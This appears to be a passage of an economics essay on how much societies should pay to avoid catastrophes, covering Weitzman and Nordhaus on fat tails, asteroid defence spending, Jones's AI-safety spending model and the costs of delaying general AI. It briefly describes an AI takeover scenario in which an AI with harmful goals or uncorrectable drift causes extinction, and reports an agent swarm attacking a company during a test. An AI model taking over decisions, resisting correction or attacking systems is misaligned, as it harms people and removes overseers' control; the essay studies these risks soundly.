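Weitzman knew that no society would pay an infinite amount. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption, the level at which a society dies, and tied it to something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. If that value is about 100 years of consumption per person, close to the ordinary value of a statistical life, the floor is about 1 per cent of today's consumption. If it is 1,000 years, the floor is 0.1 per cent. In the table, lowering the floor from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent adds the bottom row and raises the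 fat-tail total from 11 to 111. The result therefore depends more on the value of civilisation than on anything else in the calculation, and nobody has measured that value. Weitzman thought the ordinary value of a statistical life might be much too small for this calculation.

### When the theorem applies

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, including that utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 100 billion billion, and no real society would do that. Weitzman's floor avoids this result, but the answer then depends on where he sets the floor.

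A fat tail alone also doesn't make the expected value of an extra dollar infinite. In Nordhaus's simplified version, risk aversion must be greater than 1 + k, where k measures how quickly the tail thins out. He estimated k from economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Periods in which output fell by at least 15 per cent made up 11 per cent of the record, and falls of more than half made up 1.1 per cent. His estimate of about 3 means risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which he considered higher than people normally show.

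This part of his reply is weaker than it looks. Hammitt notes that many estimates of relative risk aversion are above 5. Nordhaus's own figure for k drops to about 2.4 for the worst disasters, which matter most here. A country in ruins in 1990 could also still import food and receive aid, which it couldn't do if every other country were in ruins too.

Nordhaus also argued that 400,000 years of data from an Antarctic ice core rule out more than about 12°C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. Weitzman had already answered in his original paper that an upper limit on warming does not put an upper limit on damage, because nobody knows what 12°C of warming would do.

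Nordhaus's best point is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policy. How much a government should spend depends on how much of the danger the money would remove. If no available measure can stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect the budget, however terrible they are. Nordhaus therefore has the stronger argument about infinite payments. Weitzman's lasting point is that when a disaster could end a civilisation, the amount worth paying to reduce the risk depends on a number that can't be estimated from wage data.

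### Several catastrophes at once

A society that could afford to prevent any one catastrophe may not be able to afford to prevent them all. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that preventing every catastrophe may be a mistake even when preventing each one alone would be worth the cost.

For example, suppose a society has an income of $100 per person and faces four equally bad catastrophes. Preventing each one costs $15 per person, and people would pay up to 20 per cent of their remaining income to prevent it.

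| Catastrophe | Income left before paying | Most people would pay | Cost | Worth preventing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $100 | $20 | $15 | Yes |
| Second | $85 | $17 | $15 | Yes |
| Third | $70 | $14 | $15 | No |
| Fourth | $70 | $14 | $15 | No |

Four separate studies, each starting from an income of $100, would recommend all four measures, but the society should buy only two. It doesn't matter which two, because the catastrophes are identical. Real catastrophes differ in cost, probability and severity, so the best combination is hard to guess. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* reproduces Martin and Pindyck's results for seven catastrophes, including a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism and earthquakes. Which of them are worth averting depends in a complicated way on how patient and risk-averse people are.

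The amounts are large enough for this to matter. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, put the willingness to pay to avoid major pandemics at 10 per cent or more of annual consumption. A country that paid that much would have noticeably less to spend on the next danger. If the four measures in the example cost 15 cents each instead of $15, people could buy them all and hardly feel poorer, so studying them one at a time would do no harm.

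### The people who would never be born

Adding up the value of present lives leaves out everyone who would have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors of the first war could rebuild, while the second would prevent all future human history. He expected most people to think the opposite.

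How much this adds depends mostly on discounting. About 130 million people are born each year. If that continued indefinitely, and if we counted each birth prevented as equal to one death, extinction would cost the following:

| Discount rate | Future lives lost, in present terms | Total loss, as a multiple of 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.3 billion | 1.5 |
| 1% | 13 billion | 2.6 |
| 0.1% | 130 billion | 17 |

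Counting future people increases the loss by about half at the discount rates governments normally use. If the rate is close to zero, future people account for almost all of the loss, and the estimate depends mainly on a guess about how long humanity would otherwise last.

The contrary view is that a person who is never conceived loses nothing. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills 8 billion people, but the centuries without people that follow harm no one. Chevalier (2025) points out in *Existential AI risk* that philosophers don't all agree that extinction is bad. The value of a statistical life can't settle the dispute, because it measures what living people will pay for their own safety.

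Living people might still pay more to avoid extinction than to avoid an equal risk of death that threatens only themselves. In the standard model that Hammitt uses, death is less bad for people who can leave something to their children. If the children die too, they can't inherit, so the loss is greater. Economists are wary of adding this extra loss to the total, because the total already includes the children's deaths.

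Carl Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need to resolve any of this before acting. They say ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only the lives of present citizens, already justifies spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They think concern for future generations should play only a limited role in public policy, partly because citizens would not accept the sacrifices it could require.

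Suppose a programme lowers by 1 in 10,000 the chance that a catastrophe kills all 340 million Americans. It saves 34,000 lives on average, and at $14.1 million each it is worth about $480 billion, or roughly 1.6 per cent of a year's GDP. Each person's risk falls by an amount typical of the wage studies behind the price, and the cost is $1,410 a head, so people's limited wealth hardly restricts what they could pay. The weak point is the 1 in 10,000, because researchers can't estimate extinction risk by counting past cases, as they can with deaths in different occupations. If the true reduction is 1 in a million, the programme is worth $4.8 billion.

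### What Americans have paid to avoid asteroids

Asteroids are one extinction threat for which both rough probabilities and spending records exist. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find at least 90 per cent of the nearby objects 140 metres or more across by 2020, but then provided very little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015. In 2022 NASA's DART mission struck an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city, and changed its path. Chevalier worked out what value of an American life would explain this spending.

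She put the annual chance of an asteroid strike that might cause civilisation to collapse at 1 in 700,000, and that of a "city-killer" strike at 1 in 20,000. She multiplied the second figure by 0.02 because the United States covers about 2 per cent of the Earth's surface.

annual risk = 1/700,000 + 0.02 × 1/20,000 = about 2.4 in a million

Her rough guess was that NASA's work had permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000. She put the cost at $3 billion, which she considered a high estimate because, by her count, the country had spent less than $2 billion between 2015 and 2024 and about $300 million in 2025.

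implied value per life = $3 billion / (0.000012 × 340 million) = about $0.75 million

This is about a twentieth of HHS's $14.1 million. Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person as the United States, but the value of a statistical life is also about half as high there, so spending relative to that value looks much the same.

Several of the inputs make the result too low. The sum treats a city-killer that lands anywhere in the United States as if it killed all 340 million Americans, and that accounts for about 40 per cent of the risk. The larger asteroid might also leave many survivors, and astronomers have to keep watching the sky. This table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the earlier changes:

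| Assumption | Expected US deaths averted in ten years | Implied value per life |
|---|---|---|
| Chevalier's figures | 4,080 | $0.74 million |
| A city-killer kills 1 million Americans | 2,430 | $1.2 million |
| The larger asteroid kills a quarter of Americans | 610 | $4.9 million |
| Monitoring costs another $300 million a year | 610 | $9.8 million |
| NASA's work cuts the risk from larger asteroids by a fifth, not a half | 250 | $24 million |

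The new numbers are invented but plausible. DART moved a small asteroid, and nobody has tried to move one that could threaten civilisation. These changes all raise the price, but other reasonable assumptions would lower it. If the benefits last 50 years, the first $3 billion is spread over many more lives, and the price falls from $9.8 million to about $5.9 million. Counting everyone on Earth would reduce Chevalier's figure to around $50,000 per life, although each country can leave the others to pay, as with climate policy.

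The calculation also assumes that each further dollar would buy as much safety as the last. If the next $3 billion removed only a tenth of the remaining risk, saving a life would cost about $7.4 million on Chevalier's figures. A government that stopped after the first $3 billion might then value a life at anything up to that amount, so its spending sets only a minimum for that value, as with the crash barriers. The unfunded order of 2005 comes closest to setting a maximum, but we can't turn it into a price without knowing what a full search would have cost and how much risk it would have removed.

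Chevalier suggests two explanations for the low spending. People may think extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may care a lot but be unable to judge whether a budget is large enough when the probability is so small. The polling fits the second better. In a 2023 Pew survey she cites, 60 per cent of American adults gave asteroid defence the highest priority for NASA, and only 9 per cent thought the agency shouldn't do it. But respondents didn't have to give anything up to call it a priority, and few voters could say whether $300 million a year is a lot or a little to spend on a danger of 1 in 700,000.

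## The argument from pandemic losses to spending on AI safety

NASA's asteroid budget suggests that Americans pay little to avoid extinction. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones bases his estimate on the pandemic instead, and argues that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to make an AI catastrophe less likely is justified under most assumptions. An existential risk is a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future. Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI, and a separate paper from 2024 considers whether they should.

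### From 4 per cent of GDP to a budget for AI

The argument from the pandemic is short:

1. The United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP when Covid-19 posed a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent.
2. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large.
3. A comparable investment in reducing the AI risk could therefore be worthwhile.

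Jones's second argument doesn't depend on the pandemic. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If the risk falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending about 5 per cent of GDP every year.

Jones has become slightly more cautious without changing the numbers. In January 2025 Jones called spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP "likely optimal", but in the March draft Jones said only that it "could be optimal". The summary of the published chapter keeps the draft's headline figures but extends the period of danger from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two". The longer period makes the second premise easier to accept, since a risk has more time to reach 0.3 per cent.

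The evidence for that premise is a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Lashkari (2023) warns that framing and people's trouble with small probabilities may distort such answers. His slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, are dated 2023 but discuss the 2025 paper. He quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AI society AAAI, who complained that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

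*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) lists other estimates, from below 0.01 per cent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to above 95 per cent (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI). Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38 per cent.

Growiec and Prettner note that such figures usually cover the whole century, whereas Jones needs a risk for the next decade or two. Spread evenly over 75 years, a 5 per cent risk comes to about 0.7 per cent a decade, still more than double the pandemic's 0.3 per cent. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent comes to only 0.05 per cent a decade. But the risk could be concentrated in the years when general AI first appears. So the premise matches what many experts believe, but nobody can check their estimates against past cases.

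### What the 4 per cent bought

Four per cent of $85,000 is $3,400 per person. If that had removed a 0.3 per cent risk of death, the implied cost per life saved would be about $1.1 million ($3,400 / 0.003).

But 0.3 per cent is roughly the share of people who died, not the share the precautions saved. Jones's own figure of 1.3 million American deaths is a little under 0.4 per cent of the population. Nobody knows how many more would have died without the precautions. If the total would have been 0.81 per cent, as the Imperial College projections implied, the response saved about 0.5 per cent of the population and cost roughly $670,000 per life saved. If it saved only 0.1 per cent, it cost $3.4 million per life.

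Jones puts "spent" in quotation marks because the cost was lost economic activity, much of it due to private caution rather than government orders.

The precedent and the official price of a life also disagree. At $10 million per life, removing a 0.3 per cent risk would be worth $30,000 a head, or 35 per cent of a year's GDP, nearly nine times what the country gave up. Hall and colleagues, one of whom was Jones, had already produced a lower figure by allowing for the victims' ages. They assumed that those who died would have lived another 14.5 years on average, and valued each of those years at six times annual consumption:

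0.44% × 6 × 14.5 = 38% of a year's consumption

Each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last, and allowing for this reduced the estimate to 28 per cent. Jones (2025) describes the result as 28 per cent of GDP, but the original figure is a share of consumption, equivalent to just under a fifth of GDP. That is still almost five times the 4 per cent that Americans gave up, though the estimate is for a somewhat higher risk.

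As with Britain's late lockdown, the low implied price is weak evidence of how much people valued lives. Jones says the analogy has many limitations and that there is "little sense" that 4 per cent was the right amount. At $10 million per life, losing 4 per cent of GDP was worthwhile if it prevented at least about 116,000 American deaths, so that loss could have been far too little or about right.

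The amount worth spending on AI safety depends heavily on whether a life is valued by the pandemic precedent of $1.1 million or at a price of $10 million. At $1.1 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction is worth about 13 per cent of one year's GDP, or 1.3 per cent a year for a decade. At $10 million, it is worth nearly 12 per cent a year for a decade. The pandemic figure may be too low because extinction would kill people of every age. The average American has about 40 years left, so valuing each year of life equally would justify paying nearly three times as much per death as for a typical Covid victim.

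The pandemic was also short. Jones concedes that the analogy is weak here, since he proposes a sacrifice repeated every year for a decade. Lashkari suggests comparing AI with climate change instead, and cites an estimate that the United States spends 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP on mitigating or preventing it. That spending is close to Jones's minimum of 1 per cent, and it continues for years and protects people everywhere, as spending on AI safety would. But climate risks are easier to predict, and some of the money buys clean power that is worth having anyway.

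### How the model sets a budget

Most of the weight in Jones's paper rests on a model rather than on the pandemic. A typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. At the end of a period of about ten years, either the catastrophe happens or everyone goes on living. The person should keep spending on safety until one more dollar does as much harm as good:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

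The left side is the welfare lost by consuming a dollar less. On the right, −δ′(x) is the fall in the probability of extinction that the dollar buys, V is the welfare of the life that would follow, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones rearranges it into a simpler form, where s is the share of income that goes to safety:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

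Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage fall in the risk when everyone spends 1 per cent more on reducing it. Jones suggests that it is at least 0.01. An increase of 1 per cent in spending would then lower a 1 per cent risk to 0.9999 per cent, and doubling the spending would lower it to about 0.993 per cent. The value of life is $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000, or about 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 per cent, this gives:

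0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

The figure of 1.8 per cent of GDP comes from this calculation. The three inputs are guesses at lower limits, and Jones acknowledges that the calculation ignores how effectiveness, risk and consumption change as spending rises.

The full model allows for those changes. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1 per cent, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction, lowering the risk to 0.75 per cent. Under these assumptions, Jones finds that people should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years, leaving a risk of 0.67 per cent.

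The same formula explains why the answer is so much higher than 1.8 per cent. At the best level of spending, the elasticity in the full model is 0.275, more than 27 times the rough guess. The other two terms are smaller, with a remaining risk of 0.67 per cent and a life worth about 100 years of consumption. A life is worth less because people will be ten years older when the danger arrives and because, with less to consume, they feel each further cut more.

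Jones then ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 per cent. Recommended spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of them, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. In slides from August 2025, Jones reported the same results but described a smaller amount, a third of 1 per cent of GDP or about $100 billion a year, as "straightforward" to justify.

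### Ten years of spending

The model's results conflict with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years costs each person 1.58 years' income. The model treats income and consumption as the same, so at $56,000 a year that is about $88,000. This spending lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, so it costs about $27 million per life saved. But the model assumes a life is worth $10 million today and $7.5 million when the danger arrives.

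Jones's explanation of the model contains the same conflict. He calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60 per cent of one year's GDP, but in the baseline people spend 158 per cent of a year's GDP to remove two thirds of that risk.

The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten-year period, but the value of a life in single years of consumption. A life worth 180 years of consumption is worth only 18 ten-year periods of it, so using 180 overstates the value of lives tenfold relative to the cost of saving them.

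This table applies the implied cost per life to several of the cases in Jones's draft. Each row changes one assumption in the baseline.

| Case | Recommended share of GDP each year | Total fall in risk (percentage points) | Implied cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.33 | $27 million |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% | 0.11 | $42 million |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0.80 | $16 million |
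| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.07 | $50 million |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.07 | $54 million |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0.22 | $21 million |
| The danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.22 | $21 million |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.38 | $30 million |

In every case, safety costs more per life than the $5 million or $10 million used in the model as the value of a life. Even the first dollar spent in the baseline buys safety at about $16 million per life, so a person who valued life at either amount would spend nothing.

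Correcting the units has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8 per cent that Jones derives for a 1 per cent risk applies to a 10 per cent risk, and his 8.3 per cent for a 0.5 per cent risk applies to a 5 per cent risk. Under the baseline's other assumptions, optimal spending in the corrected model is zero if the risk is below about 2.4 per cent. The simulations contain the same units error, so their average is also too high, and more than a third of the runs should have given zero.

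The rough estimate of 1.8 per cent is a total of $1,000 a head (0.01 × 1% × $10 million), expressed as a share of one year's consumption. Spread over a decade, it is $100 a head each year, or about $34 billion a year for the whole country. That is a large sum, but only about a ninth of 1 per cent of GDP ($310 billion).

Anyone who accepts the median survey estimate of 5 per cent and applies it to the next decade can still defend spending about 8 per cent of GDP a year under the other baseline assumptions. Concern for people not yet born can also justify large spending. Jones tries counting one future generation as large as today's population and valuing each of those lives at twice a current one. With the units corrected, that supports about 5 per cent of GDP a year even at a 1 per cent risk. But the baseline no longer supports the claim that a 1 per cent risk justifies large spending on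 purely selfish grounds.

### Giving up a growth explosion

Using a different approach, Growiec and Prettner similarly conclude that a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a great deal to avoid extinction, and might even give up general AI if the risk could not be reduced to zero.

One of their comparisons can be read as a price. Without an AI takeover of major decisions, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year. With one, it grows by 30 per cent a year, but there is some chance that the AI's goals conflict with human survival and everyone dies at once. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the highest risk the planner would accept depends on risk aversion:

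| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

(The text of the article gives the middle figure as 0.0028 per cent, but its own table has a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1, which most studies of individuals also support. At a value of 1.5, avoiding a 0.28 per cent chance of extinction is worth as much as the whole acceleration in growth, which would make the economy about 17 times as large after ten years. Americans gave up 4 per cent of GDP in a pandemic that killed roughly 0.28 per cent of them.

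When risk aversion is above 1, welfare has an upper limit however much people consume, and that enormous willingness to pay depends on this limit. The results in the article's tables are consistent with starting consumption of about 47,000 times what a person needs to survive. At that level, with risk aversion of 1.5, people's welfare is already above 99 per cent of the limit, so further growth can add little. If today's consumption were 50 times subsistence, the same calculation would put the highest acceptable risk at nearly 9 per cent.

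Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows whether people's attitudes to ordinary changes in income also describe their attitudes to extinction, and they ask readers to treat the results with caution. Their model supports paying something to avoid extinction under every assumption they try, but it is much less informative about how much to pay.

### What the money would buy

The results of Jones's model depend heavily on how much risk a dollar removes, and no data exist on that. Lashkari put two question marks over the 0.01 in his slides. In the full model, Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would eliminate between zero and 99 per cent of the removable risk, with every value equally likely. That is a reasonable way to express ignorance, but the model's average result still depends on this assumed distribution.

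None of the simulations includes the possibility that spending increases the risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) worried that $100 billion a year might do so, noting that many people who work on AI risk already accuse one another of increasing it. Safety research can also make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. If half of a programme's projects lowered the risk and the other half raised it by as much, the programme would save no lives on average, however much it cost.

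The structure of the danger also limits what a successful programme can achieve. Growiec and Prettner break down the probability of AI doom, meaning human extinction or permanent loss of control, into four parts:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that general AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that its goals are harmful from the start, and p₄ the chance that an AI with good goals later goes wrong and people can't correct it. If all four are 50 per cent, the total is about 19 per cent. If researchers then halve p₃ to 25 per cent, the total falls only to about 16 per cent, because more AIs start with good goals and half of those still go wrong later.

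A much smaller budget is easier to defend, because the first money spent may go to the best projects. Spending $10 billion would cost each American about $29. With each life valued at $10 million, it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 3 in a million. Spending 1 per cent of GDP for a year would have to lower it by about 1 in 11,000. Jones's formula for effectiveness treats the first few billion dollars as only slightly more productive than the next few, but they may do far more good than the rest. If so, the case for spending more than now would be stronger, but the case for spending 8 per cent of GDP would be weaker.

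Spending on safety may also be hard to separate from decisions about AI itself. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect how companies develop AI. Testing an AI system for six months before release costs little in salaries but a lot in postponed sales, and Jones's model includes no such delay.

### Who would pay

In Jones's model, a single typical person pays for safety and receives the benefit. Chevalier objects that no government is in that position. During the pandemic, people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But if American researchers find a way to prevent AI from causing extinction, they protect everyone in the world.

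If the United States spent 1 per cent of GDP, or $310 billion, and lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 11,000, it would on average save about 31,000 Americans, at a cost of $10 million each. It would also save about 700,000 people elsewhere, whose governments would pay nothing. Counting everyone, the cost would be about $425,000 per life. The benefit to Americans alone barely justifies the spending, and they would be better off if Europe or China paid for it. Every government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, as with cuts in carbon emissions.

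American safety research lowers the risk even if other countries free-ride on it. But Chevalier warns that if the United States restricts its own AI companies, other countries, especially poorer ones that have more to gain from rapid growth, may respond by taking more risks. Americans would then lose some output, and the risk would fall by less than planned or not at all.

Companies face the same temptation. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each acts in its own interest and all end up worse off. Each lab keeps racing because slowing down wouldn't stop its rivals, and because it may believe it is safer than they are. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, and international agreements like those on nuclear weapons. He adds that AI could be harder to control than nuclear weapons, because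 billions of people might have access to it.

In the same interview, Jones said he couldn't give the exact figure but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That claim is easier to defend than the figure of 8 per cent of GDP, because it requires only that some projects would work and that a government would be willing to pay for them. Chevalier reported in September 2025 that Congress and the president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

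## How much risk a delay of general AI must remove to be worth its cost

In Jones's 2025 spending model, people pay for safety work and general AI still arrives on schedule. A delay, by contrast, needs little money up front, but everyone waits longer for the benefits of general AI, such as higher incomes and better medicine. That loss doesn't appear in any government budget, so economists have to estimate it.

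### The slowdown proposed in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also pointed to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

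Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the models of that period to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal. But he gave no figure for the risk, or for how much a delay of a year or two would lower it.

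In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed his September essay, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

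The US administration took the opposite view. President Trump blamed "negative forces" for the warnings (Duster, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026) and said that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Two weeks later he promised never to "stifle" the technology and said there was no second place in the race with China (The Korea Times, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). Pierre Yared, then acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, had argued on more economic grounds in February that the government did not want to prevent the build-out of AI through overregulation (Niquette and Shirley, *White House economist dismisses Citrini AI risk report as 'science fiction'*, 2026).

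Yared worries about lost output, which the calculation below tries to measure. Trump is mostly concerned about falling behind China. If only American companies slowed down, general AI might arrive almost as soon, so the calculation applies only to a delay that postpones general AI regardless of who builds it.

### From lost income to a break-even risk

The break-even risk reduction is the fall in the probability of catastrophe at which a delay's benefit equals its cost. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and lost income is the only cost, it is:

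break-even risk reduction = present value of lost income per person / price of a life

Suppose, as an illustration, that general AI raises economic growth from 2 per cent a year to 3 per cent. If it arrives a year late, the economy grows by 2 per cent that year instead of 3. Growth then rises to 3 per cent, but income stays about 1 per cent below what it would have been without the delay. On an income of $86,000, that is a loss of about $860 a year.

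The loss grows with income. If we discount future money at 5 per cent a year while the loss grows by 3 per cent, the net discount rate is 2 per cent. The loss over 40 years is then worth about $23,500 today.

$23,500 / $10 million = 0.00235, or about 0.24 percentage points

At $10 million per life, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.24 percentage points. At HHS's value of $14.1 million, the threshold is 0.17 points. At $1.1 million, the value implied by Jones's pandemic figures, it is 2.1 points.

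Whether a year could do that much depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with. If it is 5 per cent, the median in one version of the survey of AI researchers, a year of safety work has to remove about a twentieth of it. If it is 0.38 per cent, as superforecasters estimated, the year has to remove more than 60 per cent of it. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, a year's delay is not worth its cost even if it removes the risk entirely.

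### What the pauses of 2026 cost

The pauses companies made were much shorter than a year. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable model for a little over two weeks. In November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

A six-week pause may delay general AI by less than six weeks, because researchers can keep working on other things. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long such measures would delay general AI. The table shows the cost of his median estimates at the same rate as the one-year delay, about $64 per person per day.

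| Measure | Modelled delay | Income lost per person | Break-even fall in risk, at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | $130–$190 | 0.001–0.002 points |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | about 4 weeks | $1,800 | 0.02 points |
| 60–90 day waiting period | 3.5–5 months | $6,900–$9,800 | 0.07–0.10 points |
| Amodei's "extra year" | 1 year | $23,500 | 0.24 points |
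| Two years | 2 years | $47,000 | 0.47 points |

(For the waiting periods, the delay is to AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. For the training run, it is to the arrival of dangerous capabilities.)

Lifland warns that the estimates are highly uncertain and thinks the one for the training run is slightly too low. The waiting periods also have to apply throughout the period of rapid progress to cause this much delay. Even so, the table suggests that six weeks without one training run is a small sacrifice, because it delays general AI very little. To be worth it, the pause has to lower the risk of extinction by between 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 50,000.

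Lifland wants a far longer slowdown. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to keep AI safe once it is much more capable than people, and he would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating an agreement with China. In this illustration, a ten-year delay would cost roughly ten times as much as a one-year delay, so it would have to remove more than 2 percentage points of risk to break even at $10 million per life. Someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent could easily accept that, but someone who puts it at 1 per cent could not, because the delay would have to remove more risk than they think exists.

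### How much growth a delay would give up

The 1 percentage point of extra growth is the least certain number in the calculation. Jones (2025) points out in *A.I. & Economic Growth* that electricity, engines and computers all automated work without raising US growth above about 2 per cent a year. One reason may be bottlenecks. If a product needs ten steps and AI makes nine of them almost free, the tenth still limits how much a company can produce.

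Jones considers it possible that AI will merely keep growth at 2 per cent for a while longer. A delay would still be costly in that case, because if growth would have slipped to 1.5 per cent without AI, AI adds half a percentage point. At the other extreme, Growiec and Prettner expect that once machines can do all essential work, output could grow as fast as the stock of computing power, which they estimate grows 20 to 30 per cent a year.

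| Growth with general AI | Growth without it | Later income lost through a year's delay | Cost per person | Break-even at $10 million | Break-even at $1.1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% | 0.5% | $11,800 | 0.12 points | 1.1 points |
| 3% | 2% | 1% | $23,500 | 0.24 points | 2.1 points |
| 5% | 2% | 3% | $70,600 | 0.7 points | 6.4 points |
| 10% | 2% | 7% | $165,000 | 1.6 points | 15 points |
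| 30% | 2% | 22% | $518,000 | 5.2 points | 47 points |

The lower rows probably overstate the cost. They use the same net discount rate as the others, which implies that losing 1 per cent of income hurts equally however rich people become. With annual growth of 10 per cent, incomes would be 45 times as high after 40 years, and few people that rich would be much affected by losing 7 per cent. With a risk aversion of 2, the cost in the 10 per cent row falls from $165,000 to roughly $50,000, and the break-even at $10 million per life falls to 0.5 points.

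The figures in the table also depend on growth staying higher for at least 40 years. Suppose instead that general AI speeds up growth for only 20 years, after which there is nothing left for it to improve. A delay would then move those 20 years later, and income would eventually reach the same level as it would have without the delay. In the 3 per cent row, a year's delay would cost about $14,100 instead of $23,500.

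Some of the extra growth would come even during a delay. Companies would keep using the AI systems they already have, and a slowdown in general AI need not stop anyone from building narrow systems, such as ones that design drugs or read medical scans. If such narrow systems supplied half the extra growth during the delay, the $23,500 would fall to $11,800. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If companies are still learning to use last year's models, they may lose little by waiting longer for new ones.

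How much to subtract depends on the kind of delay. A limit on total computing power would slow medical research along with everything else, while a waiting period for the most capable general models would leave most medical research unaffected. A vague rule could do more damage than either. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo which found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35 per cent after it became possible that product liability law would be extended.

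### People who would die while waiting

General AI might also save lives by speeding up medical research. If so, a delay would lead to some deaths that AI could have prevented, much as closing nuclear plants led to deaths from coal smoke. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

About 0.9 per cent of Americans die each year. If general AI would halve that rate, each year without it costs 0.45 percentage points of mortality, or about 1.5 million American lives. These deaths are already in the same units as the risk of extinction, so we can add them without putting a price on life:

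0.24 + 0.45 = 0.69 percentage points

If lives lost to the delay are counted at $1.1 million each, along with lost income, a year's delay has to lower the risk of extinction by about 2.6 percentage points to be worth its cost. That is almost three times the reduction needed when only income is counted.

Halving the death rate is a generous assumption, because new drugs need years of trials and many deaths come from extreme old age, which no existing medicine cures. Even if the death rate halved only ten years after general AI arrived, a one-year delay would still postpone the halving by a year. The resulting deaths would come later, and discounting them at 2 per cent a year lowers the 0.45 points to 0.37. The figure should also exclude the benefit of any cures that narrow AI would find anyway.

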